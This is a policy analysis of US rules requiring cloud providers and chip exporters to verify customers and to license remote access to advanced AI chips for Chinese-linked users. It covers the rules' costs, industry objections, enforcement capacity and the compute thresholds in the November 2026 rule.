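The department estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. For the low estimate, it assumed 25 providers, most of which would check 100 new accounts a year. For the high estimate, it assumed 1,837 companies, nearly all of them telecoms resellers, with 1,000 new accounts each. The annual cost for each company with a customer identification programme would be roughly $14,000 at the low end and $93,000 at the high end.

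Paperwork accounts for more of the estimated cost than identity checks do. The high estimate in the Federal Register (2024) cost tables includes $71.5 million for checking customers and $72.8 million for keeping the written programmes up to date. Most of the rest is for certificates, reports and educating foreign resellers.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized web hosts, data centres and cloud providers, thought these figures were far too low. Its estimate of the cost of setting up a programme came from one of its members, and its figures for individual checks came from a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells software for such checks.

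| | Commerce Department | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 25 to 1,837 | Potentially more than 17,000 |
| Setting up a programme | 80 hours of work, $9,440 | At least a year of engineering and more than $1 million for a smaller company |
| Time for one check | 20 minutes | 31 to 210 days at banks |
| Cost of one check | $39 | $500 to $4,500 at banks |

The set-up figures differ so much partly because they cover different work. The department counted only the time a manager would need to develop the programme. The coalition's member also counted the work of rebuilding the sign-up process, which at many providers collects only billing details. Providers would also have to hire a company to verify documents and store sensitive records securely. The $1 million figure may be too high, since it comes from an unnamed company in a group that wanted the proposal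 withdrawn. But the department's figure leaves out costs that a small web host could hardly avoid.

This kind of cost burdens small companies most, because the software costs about the same whether it checks a hundred customers or a million. The department would have let a reseller adopt its supplier's written programme, which saves legal work but little engineering. The department did not count what foreign resellers would spend on their own programmes, or the time customers would spend finding documents.

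The department estimated that the rule would cost the government only $409,200, for two officials to review each of 500 notifications. But the inputs it lists, which include ten hours per official for each notification, multiply to just over $1 million. Even that would pay for only about 10,000 hours of work, or roughly five full-time officials, to supervise possibly more than a thousand companies and their resellers abroad.

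### Why providers and privacy groups objected

Large providers could afford the checks but feared losing customers. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, said the rule might drive customers to foreign providers or to less secure computers on their own premises (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or rescind Trump's order. It called such checks costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale.

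Many of the smaller providers' complaints concerned information they did not have. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that providers rarely, if ever, asked about beneficial owners, and that resellers keep their customer lists from suppliers, who could use them to take the customers. It also objected that a provider would have to check every customer to learn which ones were foreign. The rule would therefore require Americans to identify themselves too, and the coalition doubted that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allowed this.

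The coalition said that providers cannot monitor what customers run, so training reports would have to rely on what customers told them. But it also said that providers detect abuse by comparing an account's activity with its past behaviour. A provider can evidently see that thousands of chips have been busy for weeks, even if it cannot see what they are calculating. The November 2026 rule has revived a separate dispute over how much more providers should have to look at.

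The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) objected on privacy grounds that providers would build up large stores of personal data, which governments could demand and hackers could steal. The risk would be greatest for people in repressive countries who use proxy services to avoid surveillance. As foreigners, they would have had to prove their identity.

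Eleven trade associations, including Japan's electronics industry association and the Representative of German Industry and Trade, also objected in a joint letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). They warned that foreign customers might suspect American providers of collecting personal data for the police. Such suspicion could strain the arrangement under which companies send personal data from the European Union to the United States, which depends on a European Commission decision that the data will be adequately protected there. The associations suggested limiting the AI reports to customers from "countries of concern", such as China.

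The most damaging objection was that the checks would not work. In September 2023, a committee that advises the President on telecoms security had concluded that verifying foreign customers' identities was unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. A hacker can buy a stolen identity, take over a legitimate customer's account, or rent from a provider outside the United States. The committee also expected the checks to expand the market for stolen identities.

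This argument is convincing for hackers, who need only a cheap server for a few days, but much less so for companies that train large models. A developer cannot pay for a three-year, $406 million contract with a stolen credit card or move to a new cluster every week. The easiest way for it to hide its identity is to have a genuine company rent on its behalf. In the Osaka case, a check on Datasection's direct customer would have found a real Japanese company with real documents. Only a check by that company on its own customer would have revealed the user, so the duties on resellers mattered more for AI chips than the checks at sign-up.

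### How far the comparison with banks holds

Supporters of customer checks often point to banks, which have had to identify their clients for decades. In the bank survey that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited, nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees managing their checks, and most carried out between 2,000 and 4,000 checks a month. Checks that take at least a month are presumably of companies with complicated ownership, not of people opening a current account, so the figures exaggerate the cost of checking someone renting a small server. They are a better guide to the cost of establishing who owns a company like Megaspeed.

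These figures measure the effort spent on the checks, not how many criminals the checks catch. The coalition pointed out that neither the department nor the President's advisory committee had found evidence that bank rules were a useful model for the cloud.

A bank can see more of what a client does after opening an account than a cloud provider can. It processes each payment, so it knows the amount and usually the recipient, and it must report suspicious transactions to the authorities. These payments may reveal that a client lied when opening the account. A cloud provider normally sees only how many chips a customer uses and when, so it would have to rely more on the first check, which is also the easiest to pass by lying.

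Banks also work under similar rules in most countries. A client whom a New York bank turns away will face much the same questions in London or Singapore, and other banks may refuse to deal with a bank that ignores the rules. But CSET noted in 2023 that cloud computing had no harmonised international standards. A customer that disliked an American provider's questions could rent from a foreign competitor that did not ask them, as Amazon predicted.

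The comparison works best for the largest rentals, which resemble a bank's loans to big companies, with few customers, long contracts and a great deal of money at stake. Providers have commercial reasons to investigate a customer before buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips to serve it. Even at the survey's highest figure of $4,500, a check on the customer in Osaka would have cost about 0.001 per cent of the contract's value. A delay of 210 days would matter more, though a provider could make the check while waiting for the chips.

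### The case for a size threshold

A rule could therefore spare most customers by applying only to large amounts of computing power. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer checks of this kind in 2023, before the department published its draft. BSA, a trade group for software companies, also thought customer checks could play an important role if the government aimed them at the most capable AI models. It asked the department to carry out the two executive orders through separate rules.

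The department's proposal set a threshold for training reports but none for identity checks. The department considered exempting small companies but decided against it, because a hacker could use even a small provider to attack a whole network. That reasoning is sound for Trump's order, since a hacker may need only one server, but it does not apply to Biden's, since nobody can train a leading AI model on one server. By combining both aims in one rule, the department proposed to make web hosts bear costs that controlling AI chips did not require, which gave them a reason to oppose the whole rule.

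The level of the threshold determines which rentals are disclosed. At a standard level of precision, INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta could perform nearly 6 billion billion calculations a second. At that theoretical speed, which real training runs never reach, they would need about 200 days to perform 10^26 calculations. If the 615 systems in one of Alibaba's agreements with Megaspeed are racks of similar power, they would need less than 11 days. A threshold of 10^26 calculations would thus have covered Alibaba's largest known rental but probably not INF Tech's. A threshold one-tenth as high would have covered customers the size of INF Tech while still exempting anyone who rents a few servers.

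A customer could still stay below a threshold by dividing its work among providers, though this would be harder when training one large model. The proposal included no way to add up one customer's rentals from several providers. The department could have added up only the rentals that providers reported, and no provider would have reported a customer who stayed below the threshold with each of them.

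### What became of the proposal

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and the Biden administration left office the following January without issuing a final rule. On 16 January 2025 the White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025) still listed Trump's 2021 order among the orders on the cyber emergency. Four days later Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on AI.

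The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers, the two parts of the proposal that mattered most for AI chips. It left in place the instruction to verify American providers' direct customers, but that instruction had always been aimed at hackers. As of December 2026, the proposal appears not to have become a final rule.

BIS has since turned to export controls instead. In January 2026 it required certain chip buyers to screen their customers, and the November 2026 rule followed. These duties apply to exported chips, so they can bind a provider in Malaysia that the 2024 proposal would not have covered. However, they do not bind a provider that rents out chips in Virginia, as the proposal would have.

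## Conditions attached to chip sales in 2025 and 2026, and who checks them

Before November 2026, BIS did not license rentals, but it could license the sale of chips that a provider would later rent out. The seller applies for the licence and names the buyer. BIS can grant the licence on condition that the buyer checks its customers and keeps certain users off the machines. A buyer that breaks these conditions risks a penalty and may get no more chips.

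BIS has no such hold over sales that don't need a licence. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained in a letter that BIS had given G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, licence-free access to advanced chips (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS can still negotiate promises with a government, and its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* refers to "strong security conditions" in its agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

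### The May 2025 policy on training models for Chinese companies

In May 2025 the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) applied existing rules to chip rentals and described three activities that might need a licence. An exporter might need one to sell chips to a cloud provider that would train AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. A provider might need one to start using chips it already had for such training, because a change of user or use counts as an in-country transfer. A US person might need one to support the training in any way.

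BIS presented the statement as an update to its earlier opinions, which had told providers they did not need to ask about a customer's nationality. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, reads "for or on behalf of" as covering indirect customers too, so the policy would still cover a developer in Hangzhou that went through a reseller in Dubai.

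But the licence requirement applied only if the party had "knowledge" that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider could know that its customer was in Shanghai and still not need a licence. The statement also covered only training, so a Chinese company could rent chips to run a finished model.

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a New York Times report that China's armed forces had tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. Reporters learned this from military procurement documents, which a cloud provider would not normally see.

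### What a seller has to ask

Suppose a server builder in California receives an order in June 2025 from a cloud provider in Johor for 100 racks of Nvidia's newest chips. The order is worth about $380 million at the price Megaspeed's subsidiary agreed to pay. The builder needs a licence to ship to Malaysia only if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China or another country covered by the headquarters test, or if the builder knows of a forbidden use.

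BIS published its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) on the same day as the policy statement. It sets out what sellers should ask and lists eleven new warning signs. These are the ones that matter most for a cloud provider:

| What the builder should find out | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters | The buyer refuses to say or gives an incomplete answer |
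| Whether the buyer has bought such chips before | It received none before October 2022, or far more afterwards |
| Where the machines will go | Nobody can give the final address, or it belongs to a law office or virtual office |
| Whether the data centre has enough power, cooling and space | The data centre cannot confirm that it does |
| Who will use the chips remotely | The provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China |

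The builder should also get a signed statement of the intended use, and written confirmation from the data centre that the buyer may operate there. BIS recommends visiting the site or hiring an independent auditor. It advises extra scrutiny of data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. These 100 racks would draw about 14 megawatts.

Many honest buyers will show at least one warning sign. Every company founded after October 2022 fails the test on past purchases, including many of the cloud providers that emerged during the AI boom. A warning sign is therefore a reason to ask more questions before shipping, and the answers may resolve the concern.

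If the provider truthfully answers that a developer in Hangzhou will use the racks to train a commercial model, the builder has no clear duty to apply for a licence, because nothing points to weapons or military intelligence. But BIS also suggests that providers attest that they are not giving companies headquartered in China access to advanced chips for training, whatever the model is for, and this provider could not truthfully sign that. The builder must then choose between applying for a licence that the law may not require, turning down the $380 million sale, and shipping in the hope that BIS agrees with its reading of the rules.

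If the provider signs a false statement, the builder can cite that statement in its defense. If the builder also traced the ownership and visited the site without finding anything suspicious, BIS would struggle to show that it knew the statement was false. Any rule based on knowledge has this weakness, because a convincing lie protects the seller even though the chips still reach the wrong user.

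A builder that asks nothing gets no such protection. BIS forbids exporters to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning facts that would show they need a licence. BIS could point to the new company, the unnamed parent and the 14-megawatt order to argue that the builder was aware of a high probability of a violation. According to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*, the maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, which here would be $760 million. But asking nothing is not an offence in itself, so the builder would have broken no rule if the racks turned out to serve Malaysian banks.

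The guidance is not a regulation, but the law firm WilmerHale argues in *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) that it gives exporters "knowledge". Once BIS has published a warning sign, a seller can hardly claim not to have recognised it.

### The January 2026 licences for sales to China

In January 2026 BIS added promises about remote users to its licensing rules. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed exporters to apply to sell chips to buyers in China and Macau, up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which is older than the Blackwell chips in Jakarta. BIS had previously presumed that it should refuse such applications, but it would now decide each one on its merits.

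The exporter must certify that no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access to the chips. The buyer must run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks, and the exporter must send BIS a description of them, but the rule doesn't define "rigorous". The exporter must also list any intended cloud customers that are in China, Russia or six other named countries, or have their ultimate parent there. An ordinary Chinese company may therefore rent the chips, as long as the exporter discloses it to BIS.

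If the buyer is a cloud provider, the exporter must also verify that the provider and its customers will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application. Read literally, this would bar customers from publishing their models for anyone to download, as several leading Chinese developers do. If a customer published a model anyway, the provider could not recall the weights.

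Checks on the hardware are much stricter than checks on its users. An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. To check users, BIS relies on the buyer's account of its own procedures, passed on by an exporter that wants to make the sale. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the accuracy of the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate" but does not specify any. It expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application.

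The rule did not address rentals in Southeast Asia. BIS still presumes that it should refuse licences for the same chips when they are going to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. Alibaba would therefore be more likely to get a licence for its own H200s in Hangzhou than in Malaysia, where it could rent newer chips from another company.

### Confusion over the headquarters test

By the spring of 2026 some exporters doubted whether the headquarters test, which BIS had introduced in November 2023, still applied everywhere. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration rule on worldwide chip exports, moved the test for the most powerful chips into a new licence requirement for all destinations. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule's requirements, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether it had dropped the headquarters test too.

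On 31 May 2026, BIS replied in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test still applied in every country outside the United States. In June, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the test also covered servers containing the chips. Unlike the policy on training, the guidance states the test without any condition about what the seller knows. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever they operate, but Megaspeed's history shows that this can be very hard.

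The confusion may have helped China. Warren's letter to BIS quotes a Politico report that Beijing may have got access to thousands of high-end chips through an oversight. The May guidance did little about chips that had already been shipped, telling "bona fide" data centre operators they could keep using them until further notice.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) decided in May 2026 that BIS's announcement of non-enforcement itself counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. BIS did not enforce most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but exporters still had to follow a test within it that BIS did enforce.

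### Who checks the promises

BIS verifies promises mainly through end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer before or after a shipment. The Commerce Department's Inspector General describes the procedure in a report on Russia, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). Specialists in Washington search shipping records, licences and intelligence for risky transactions. They notify the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government. The officer then looks for the goods and rates the check favourable, unfavourable or unverified.

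The host government has to agree to a check, because one state's officials may not carry out inspections in another state without its consent. If the host or the buyer will not cooperate, the officer records the check as unverified. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, 94 were recorded as unverified. BIS cannot force entry, but it can put the company on a watch list.

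This procedure works poorly for rentals. When a provider signs a new customer for chips it already has, nothing crosses a border, so the specialists have no new shipping record to find. An officer who visits would need contracts, invoices and login records to identify the users. Advance notice of a visit also matters more, since a provider can close a user's account much faster than it can move a rack. Licence conditions could give officers more to inspect. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, recommends that providers log who used their machines, when and from where, and write audit rights into their contracts.

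BIS has few people for this work. In July 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that its enforcement unit had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials overseas, and that its resources were "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. A year earlier, BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). These officers monitor every kind of controlled export, from firearms to laboratory equipment.

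In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. If there were 12 of these officers for most of the year, they averaged about 135 checks each, or two or three a week. At that pace, few visits could include a close study of a data centre's customer records.

The record in China is worse, and the January 2026 licences depend on checks there. In a second report, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), the Inspector General counted 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year, against nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one in 10,000. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the total includes goods that nobody would need to inspect. A better measure is how BIS handled the 642 checks it selected over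 five years. When the auditors looked, 99 were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. BIS's managers learned this from the audit, because their computer system could not alert them to overdue checks.

Defense Department officials told the GAO, for *Export Controls* (2025), that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the reviewing agencies had agreed on them. The officials found these licences while looking up precedents for new applications. BIS said that it had eventually imposed conditions on two of the seven, and that the conditions it removed from the other five repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not apply. The GAO also found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016. BIS's funded positions grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but more than half the new ones went to an office that protects American technology supply chains, which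 is separate from export control.

BIS could still check large rentals. There are few very large clusters, and a hundred visits a year to data centres would take up about a twentieth of the checks BIS already makes. It would have to choose sites by size instead of by recent shipments, and send people who can read a cloud provider's records.

### Penalties so far

BIS has become much more willing to punish exporters, and reports that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the leading cases concern goods and software that the exporter transferred to someone else. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chip-making equipment, and Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million in civil penalties over chip-design software and hardware. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Super Micro,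 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

The AI chip cases that Morrison Foerster describes are also about smuggling. In one, prosecutors say that two people used a California company, ALX Solutions, to send chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The company was formed 20 days after the licence requirement began. It failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, which worked because the inspector was looking for physical goods.

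None of these cases involved a penalty for remote access. This is weak evidence of how well BIS could police rentals, because most rentals were lawful and the May 2025 policy covered only those with a known military or weapons use. The Inspector General found that BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case, so a three-year rental would be over before BIS closed a case under that policy.

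### Whether fear of losing supply is enough

BIS may not need to catch many offenders if buyers fear losing their supply of chips. A cloud provider depends on American technology for new chips, spare parts and software, and BIS can cut it off by putting it on the Entity List. The May 2025 policy threatened foreign companies with listing if they trained models that could support military intelligence or weapons programmes, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares the threat to a "secondary sanction", a penalty on foreigners for dealings that the sanctioning country's law does not cover.

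Lenders and landlords can put strong pressure on a company. After BIS listed Megaspeed, its landlord DayOne reportedly dropped it as a tenant, although neither BIS nor a court had found a violation. Lenders and landlords have access to a company's premises and accounts, and can do some of the policing that BIS has no staff for.

For months, however, a provider considering a Chinese customer had little reason to expect a listing. According to Warren's letter, BIS added nobody to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, after adding 465 entries in 2023. The letter also cites a Reuters report that BIS had held back from listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks.

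The threat can also deter lawful business. Arnold & Porter, in *Rescind and Replace* (2025), object that companies could be punished even if they lacked the knowledge required for a violation. A cautious provider may therefore turn away every customer with a Chinese connection, including those it could lawfully serve.

The threat of being listed by BIS is a stronger deterrent for a provider that expects to buy chips again. Datasection, which is still expanding, would lose its future business if it were listed. A company set up to serve one customer has less to fear. If that customer pays nine-tenths of the machines' price in advance, as Alibaba's deposits with Megaspeed suggest, the owner can recover most of its costs before BIS finds out who is using the machines.

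## The November 2026 US rule on remote access

A provider that does not need new chips has little to fear from a threat to its supply. Since 19 November 2026 it has also faced a licence requirement, which it can violate even if it never buys another chip. BIS created the requirement by adding § 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will give companies from China or another embargoed country access to a large amount of computing power.

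The rule is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). In the same document, BIS restricted chip shipments to five countries, tightened the rules for chip factories, and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI throughout, following an executive order, so "advanced SI semiconductors" means AI chips.

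### Who needs a licence

Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, equipment that contains them but that the EAR classify by its encryption functions, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use and that manufacturers also sell separately.

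For customers, BIS kept the headquarters test for Macau and the D:5 countries, and counted Hong Kong as part of China. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so a provider in Datasection's position could not rely on its immediate customer, NauNau, being Japanese.

The server builder in California has an order for 100 racks from a provider in Johor. In June 2025, if the provider truthfully said that a developer in Hangzhou would train a commercial model on the racks, the builder had no clear duty to apply for a licence. Under the November 2026 rule, it needs one whatever the model is for. It would need one even if the developer only wanted to run a finished model, which the May 2025 policy did not cover.

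BIS will decide applications case by case, whereas by default it refuses applications from Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad to buy such chips. Renting therefore still has a legal advantage over buying, though a much smaller one than before.

The requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. To stop suppliers from staying ignorant, BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, which is a broader check than finding where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Suppose a fund in Shenzhen owns 30 per cent of an AI company in Singapore. The headquarters test may not cover the company, but the supplier still has to find the stake and work out whether it gives the fund control.

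BIS also removed an exemption that manufacturers abroad often use. Under the EAR's *de minimis* rule, the regulations do not cover a foreign product if controlled American content makes up only a small share of its value, usually up to 25 per cent. According to Morrison Foerster, reexporters cannot rely on this rule if they know that the covered items will serve a restricted customer. A company with that knowledge would therefore need a licence to reexport a foreign system containing American chips, however little of the system's value was American.

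### What 12 million units of TPP amounts to

The licence requirement starts when a data centre provides these customers with more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of calculations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. It can do about twice as many 8-bit calculations, so its TPP is about the same with 8-bit numbers. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

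The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. All the known rentals are far above it:

| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,304 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent's reported rental in Osaka | 5,000 | 180 million | 15 |
| Tencent's reported rentals in Osaka and Sydney | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| Largest known agreement between Alibaba's Apex and Megaspeed | about 44,000, if each system is a rack of 72 | 1.6 billion | 133 |

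These figures use the B200's TPP for every chip, so they are somewhat too low for Jakarta and Sydney, where customers were due to get faster versions.

At the price Datasection agreed to pay in Osaka, 333 B200s would cost about $18 million. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would cross the threshold and draw about 0.7 megawatts, far below the 10 megawatts at which BIS's 2025 guidance advised extra scrutiny. A rental can therefore need a licence but be much too small to identify from a satellite image or a list of large data centres, so BIS will depend on providers' records to find it.

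A customer that stays just below the threshold can still train a capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, one of the best openly available models of 2024, in 2.788 million chip-hours. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same TPP. The training would take about 153 days on 758 of these chips. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, and leading models now need much more computing. But developers will be able to train more capable models below the threshold as they learn to do it with fewer calculations.

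The 2024 proposal for cloud providers would have set a far higher threshold, at 10^26 calculations. A cluster at the November rule's limit would take more than four years to perform that many, even at its theoretical top speed. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would also have had to estimate how many calculations a training run would need, often relying on the customer's word. Under the November rule, a provider multiplies the number of chips it has assigned by a figure from the manufacturer's datasheet. It does not need to know what the customer is running, which removes one of the main objections providers made in 2024.

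### Linked sites and divided rentals

A provider could easily get round a limit on each building by putting 300 B200s in each of four buildings, so BIS counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as networked facilities that work as one, sharing the load and keeping copies of the same data. A digital connection can be enough to link them.

The law firm Morrison Foerster expects much of the industry's criticism to focus on how the rule counts computing across connected sites. Large cloud companies connect their sites to move customers' work between them, and a company with sites in several countries might have to count the computing it provides at all of them. The firm advises operators to consider whether BIS would add their sites together, and whether to separate the machines that serve D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. It singles out the threshold and the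 method of aggregation as subjects for public comments.

It also matters whether the limit applies to each customer or to all restricted customers together. BIS describes it both ways in its introduction to the rule, referring to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 B200s in the same data centre. Each has less than a third of the threshold, but together they have three times the threshold. If BIS adds them up, a provider must know the nationality of fairly small customers as well as large ones.

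A customer can also divide its work among unrelated providers. If a Chinese developer rents 300 B200s from each of ten companies, its total is nine times the threshold, but no single company has exceeded it. As under the 2024 proposal, nobody would add up the rentals, because BIS receives applications only from suppliers that think they need a licence.

Divided rentals work well enough for running a finished model, but they are still a poor way to train one large model. If the developer linked the sites to train one, BIS could argue that the sites had become linked data centres. The aggregation method therefore limits training much better than it limits running models, although BIS wants to limit both. A provider might see an order for 330 B200s, just under the limit, as a warning sign, but an order for 200 would arouse less suspicion.

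### Customers who arrive after the chips

A data centre may have no Chinese customers when a supplier ships it chips, then gain one a year later. The supplier did nothing wrong, because it did not know about this use when it shipped the chips. BIS therefore requires a new licence when a data centre starts providing computing above the threshold to restricted customers. The duty to obtain the licence falls on the data centre's owner, its operator or another party "making the transfer", even if that party had no part in the original sale.

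In the example of the 4,000 chips in Johor, someone would need a US licence when the developer in Hangzhou signed up through a reseller in Dubai, even though no chips would move. The investor, the firm that runs the building and the cloud provider could each assume that one of the others would apply, so they would be wise to name the applicant in their contracts. The investor would also need the right to learn who the customers are, which it may never have asked for.

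This part of the rule depends on treating a change of customer as a transfer of the chip. The assertions that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" concern earlier deployments for such customers. If BIS accused a provider of a violation over a 2024 rental, the provider could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, interprets those opinions as having left such rentals unrestricted. BIS has a stronger case against rentals that begin after November 2026, because providers now have notice of how it interprets the law.

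Data centres that were already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which is an odd penalty for breaking a licence requirement. The reason may be legal, since it is hard to identify a new transfer that needed a licence if a rental began before the rule and nothing has changed since. BIS can still deny the provider more chips.

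Ninety days gives a provider little time to find every customer above the threshold, trace each one's ownership, question its resellers about their customers, and then apply for a licence. It must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied. The EAR normally give BIS and the departments it consults up to 90 days to decide an application, not counting certain pauses, so even a provider that applied on the first day could still be waiting in February. Many providers may also apply at once, and the head of BIS has told Congress that the agency's resources are already stretched.

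If BIS refuses, the provider must reduce the customer's access to the threshold or stop serving it. If the Osaka customer is Tencent, Datasection may have to choose between breaking a contract worth about $11 million a month and risking its future supply of chips. It could look for another tenant, but few customers need 5,000 chips at short notice. The 90 days helped Megaspeed even less, because BIS put it and Alibaba's Apex on the Entity List four days after the rule took effect.

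The deadline seems workable for the largest rentals, because a provider usually knows which customers rent thousands of chips, and most of these customers are well-known companies whose headquarters are easy to identify. Providers that sell through resellers or have many medium-sized customers near the threshold will find it hardest to meet.

### Five countries with their own licence requirement

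BIS separately requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of the five. It says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores licence requirements for three older country groups, which BIS uses for national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes.

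The licence requirement for the five countries does not depend on what the seller knows. If Aivres wanted to send INF Tech's 32 racks to the operator in Jakarta today, it would need a licence regardless of who would use them. BIS could question the buyer and attach conditions, and a false answer from the buyer would no longer allow the shipment to go ahead without a licence.

Japan and Australia are not among the five countries, so a seller can still ship chips to Osaka or Sydney without a licence unless it knows of a restricted use. BIS would learn of a rental like Tencent's only if the seller or provider recognised that it had to apply for a licence and did so. BIS chose the five because it thinks chips are likely to go missing there, which is a different problem from lawful data centres renting chips to Chinese customers.

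Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS has not published evidence for choosing each country. The Megaspeed case suggests why BIS chose four of them: the company is based in Singapore, and its records mention capacity in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. None of the rentals described earlier was in Brazil, the fifth country. Bureaucracy Times also asks how much diversion the new licences can prevent beyond what better enforcement of existing rules could. BIS could answer that its officers learn of sales that need a licence before shipment, but often learn of other sales only afterwards. Even with a licence, somebody still has to check that the buyer keeps its promises.

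Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if BIS receives the required reports. Stan describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster explains that whoever ships or transfers the chips must file them. An American cloud company can therefore open a data centre in Johor without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exclusion does not cover § 744.24, so the American company would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer.

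As well as relying on companies, BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may restrict imports from them, impose new licence requirements on chips, or lower their status in the US export control system. It may also add foreign companies and people involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them. These threats give a government a reason to police a rule that it did not make. But a government may not know about a rental that complies with all its own laws, and BIS would have to distinguish tolerating evasion from failing to notice it. Restrictions on a whole country would also affect data centres that have never had a Chinese customer.

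The changes for chip factories address another way to obtain computing power. A Chinese company could design its own AI chip, or have a company in Singapore design it, and order it from a factory in a third country. Factories and packaging firms already had to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted data centre chips, unless the designer had BIS's approval or authorisation or they could overcome the presumption in another way. BIS has now narrowed those other ways for designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in places that need a licence for AI chips, including the five countries. Factories therefore have to investigate who owns the designer as well.

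### The government's reasons and how it made the rule

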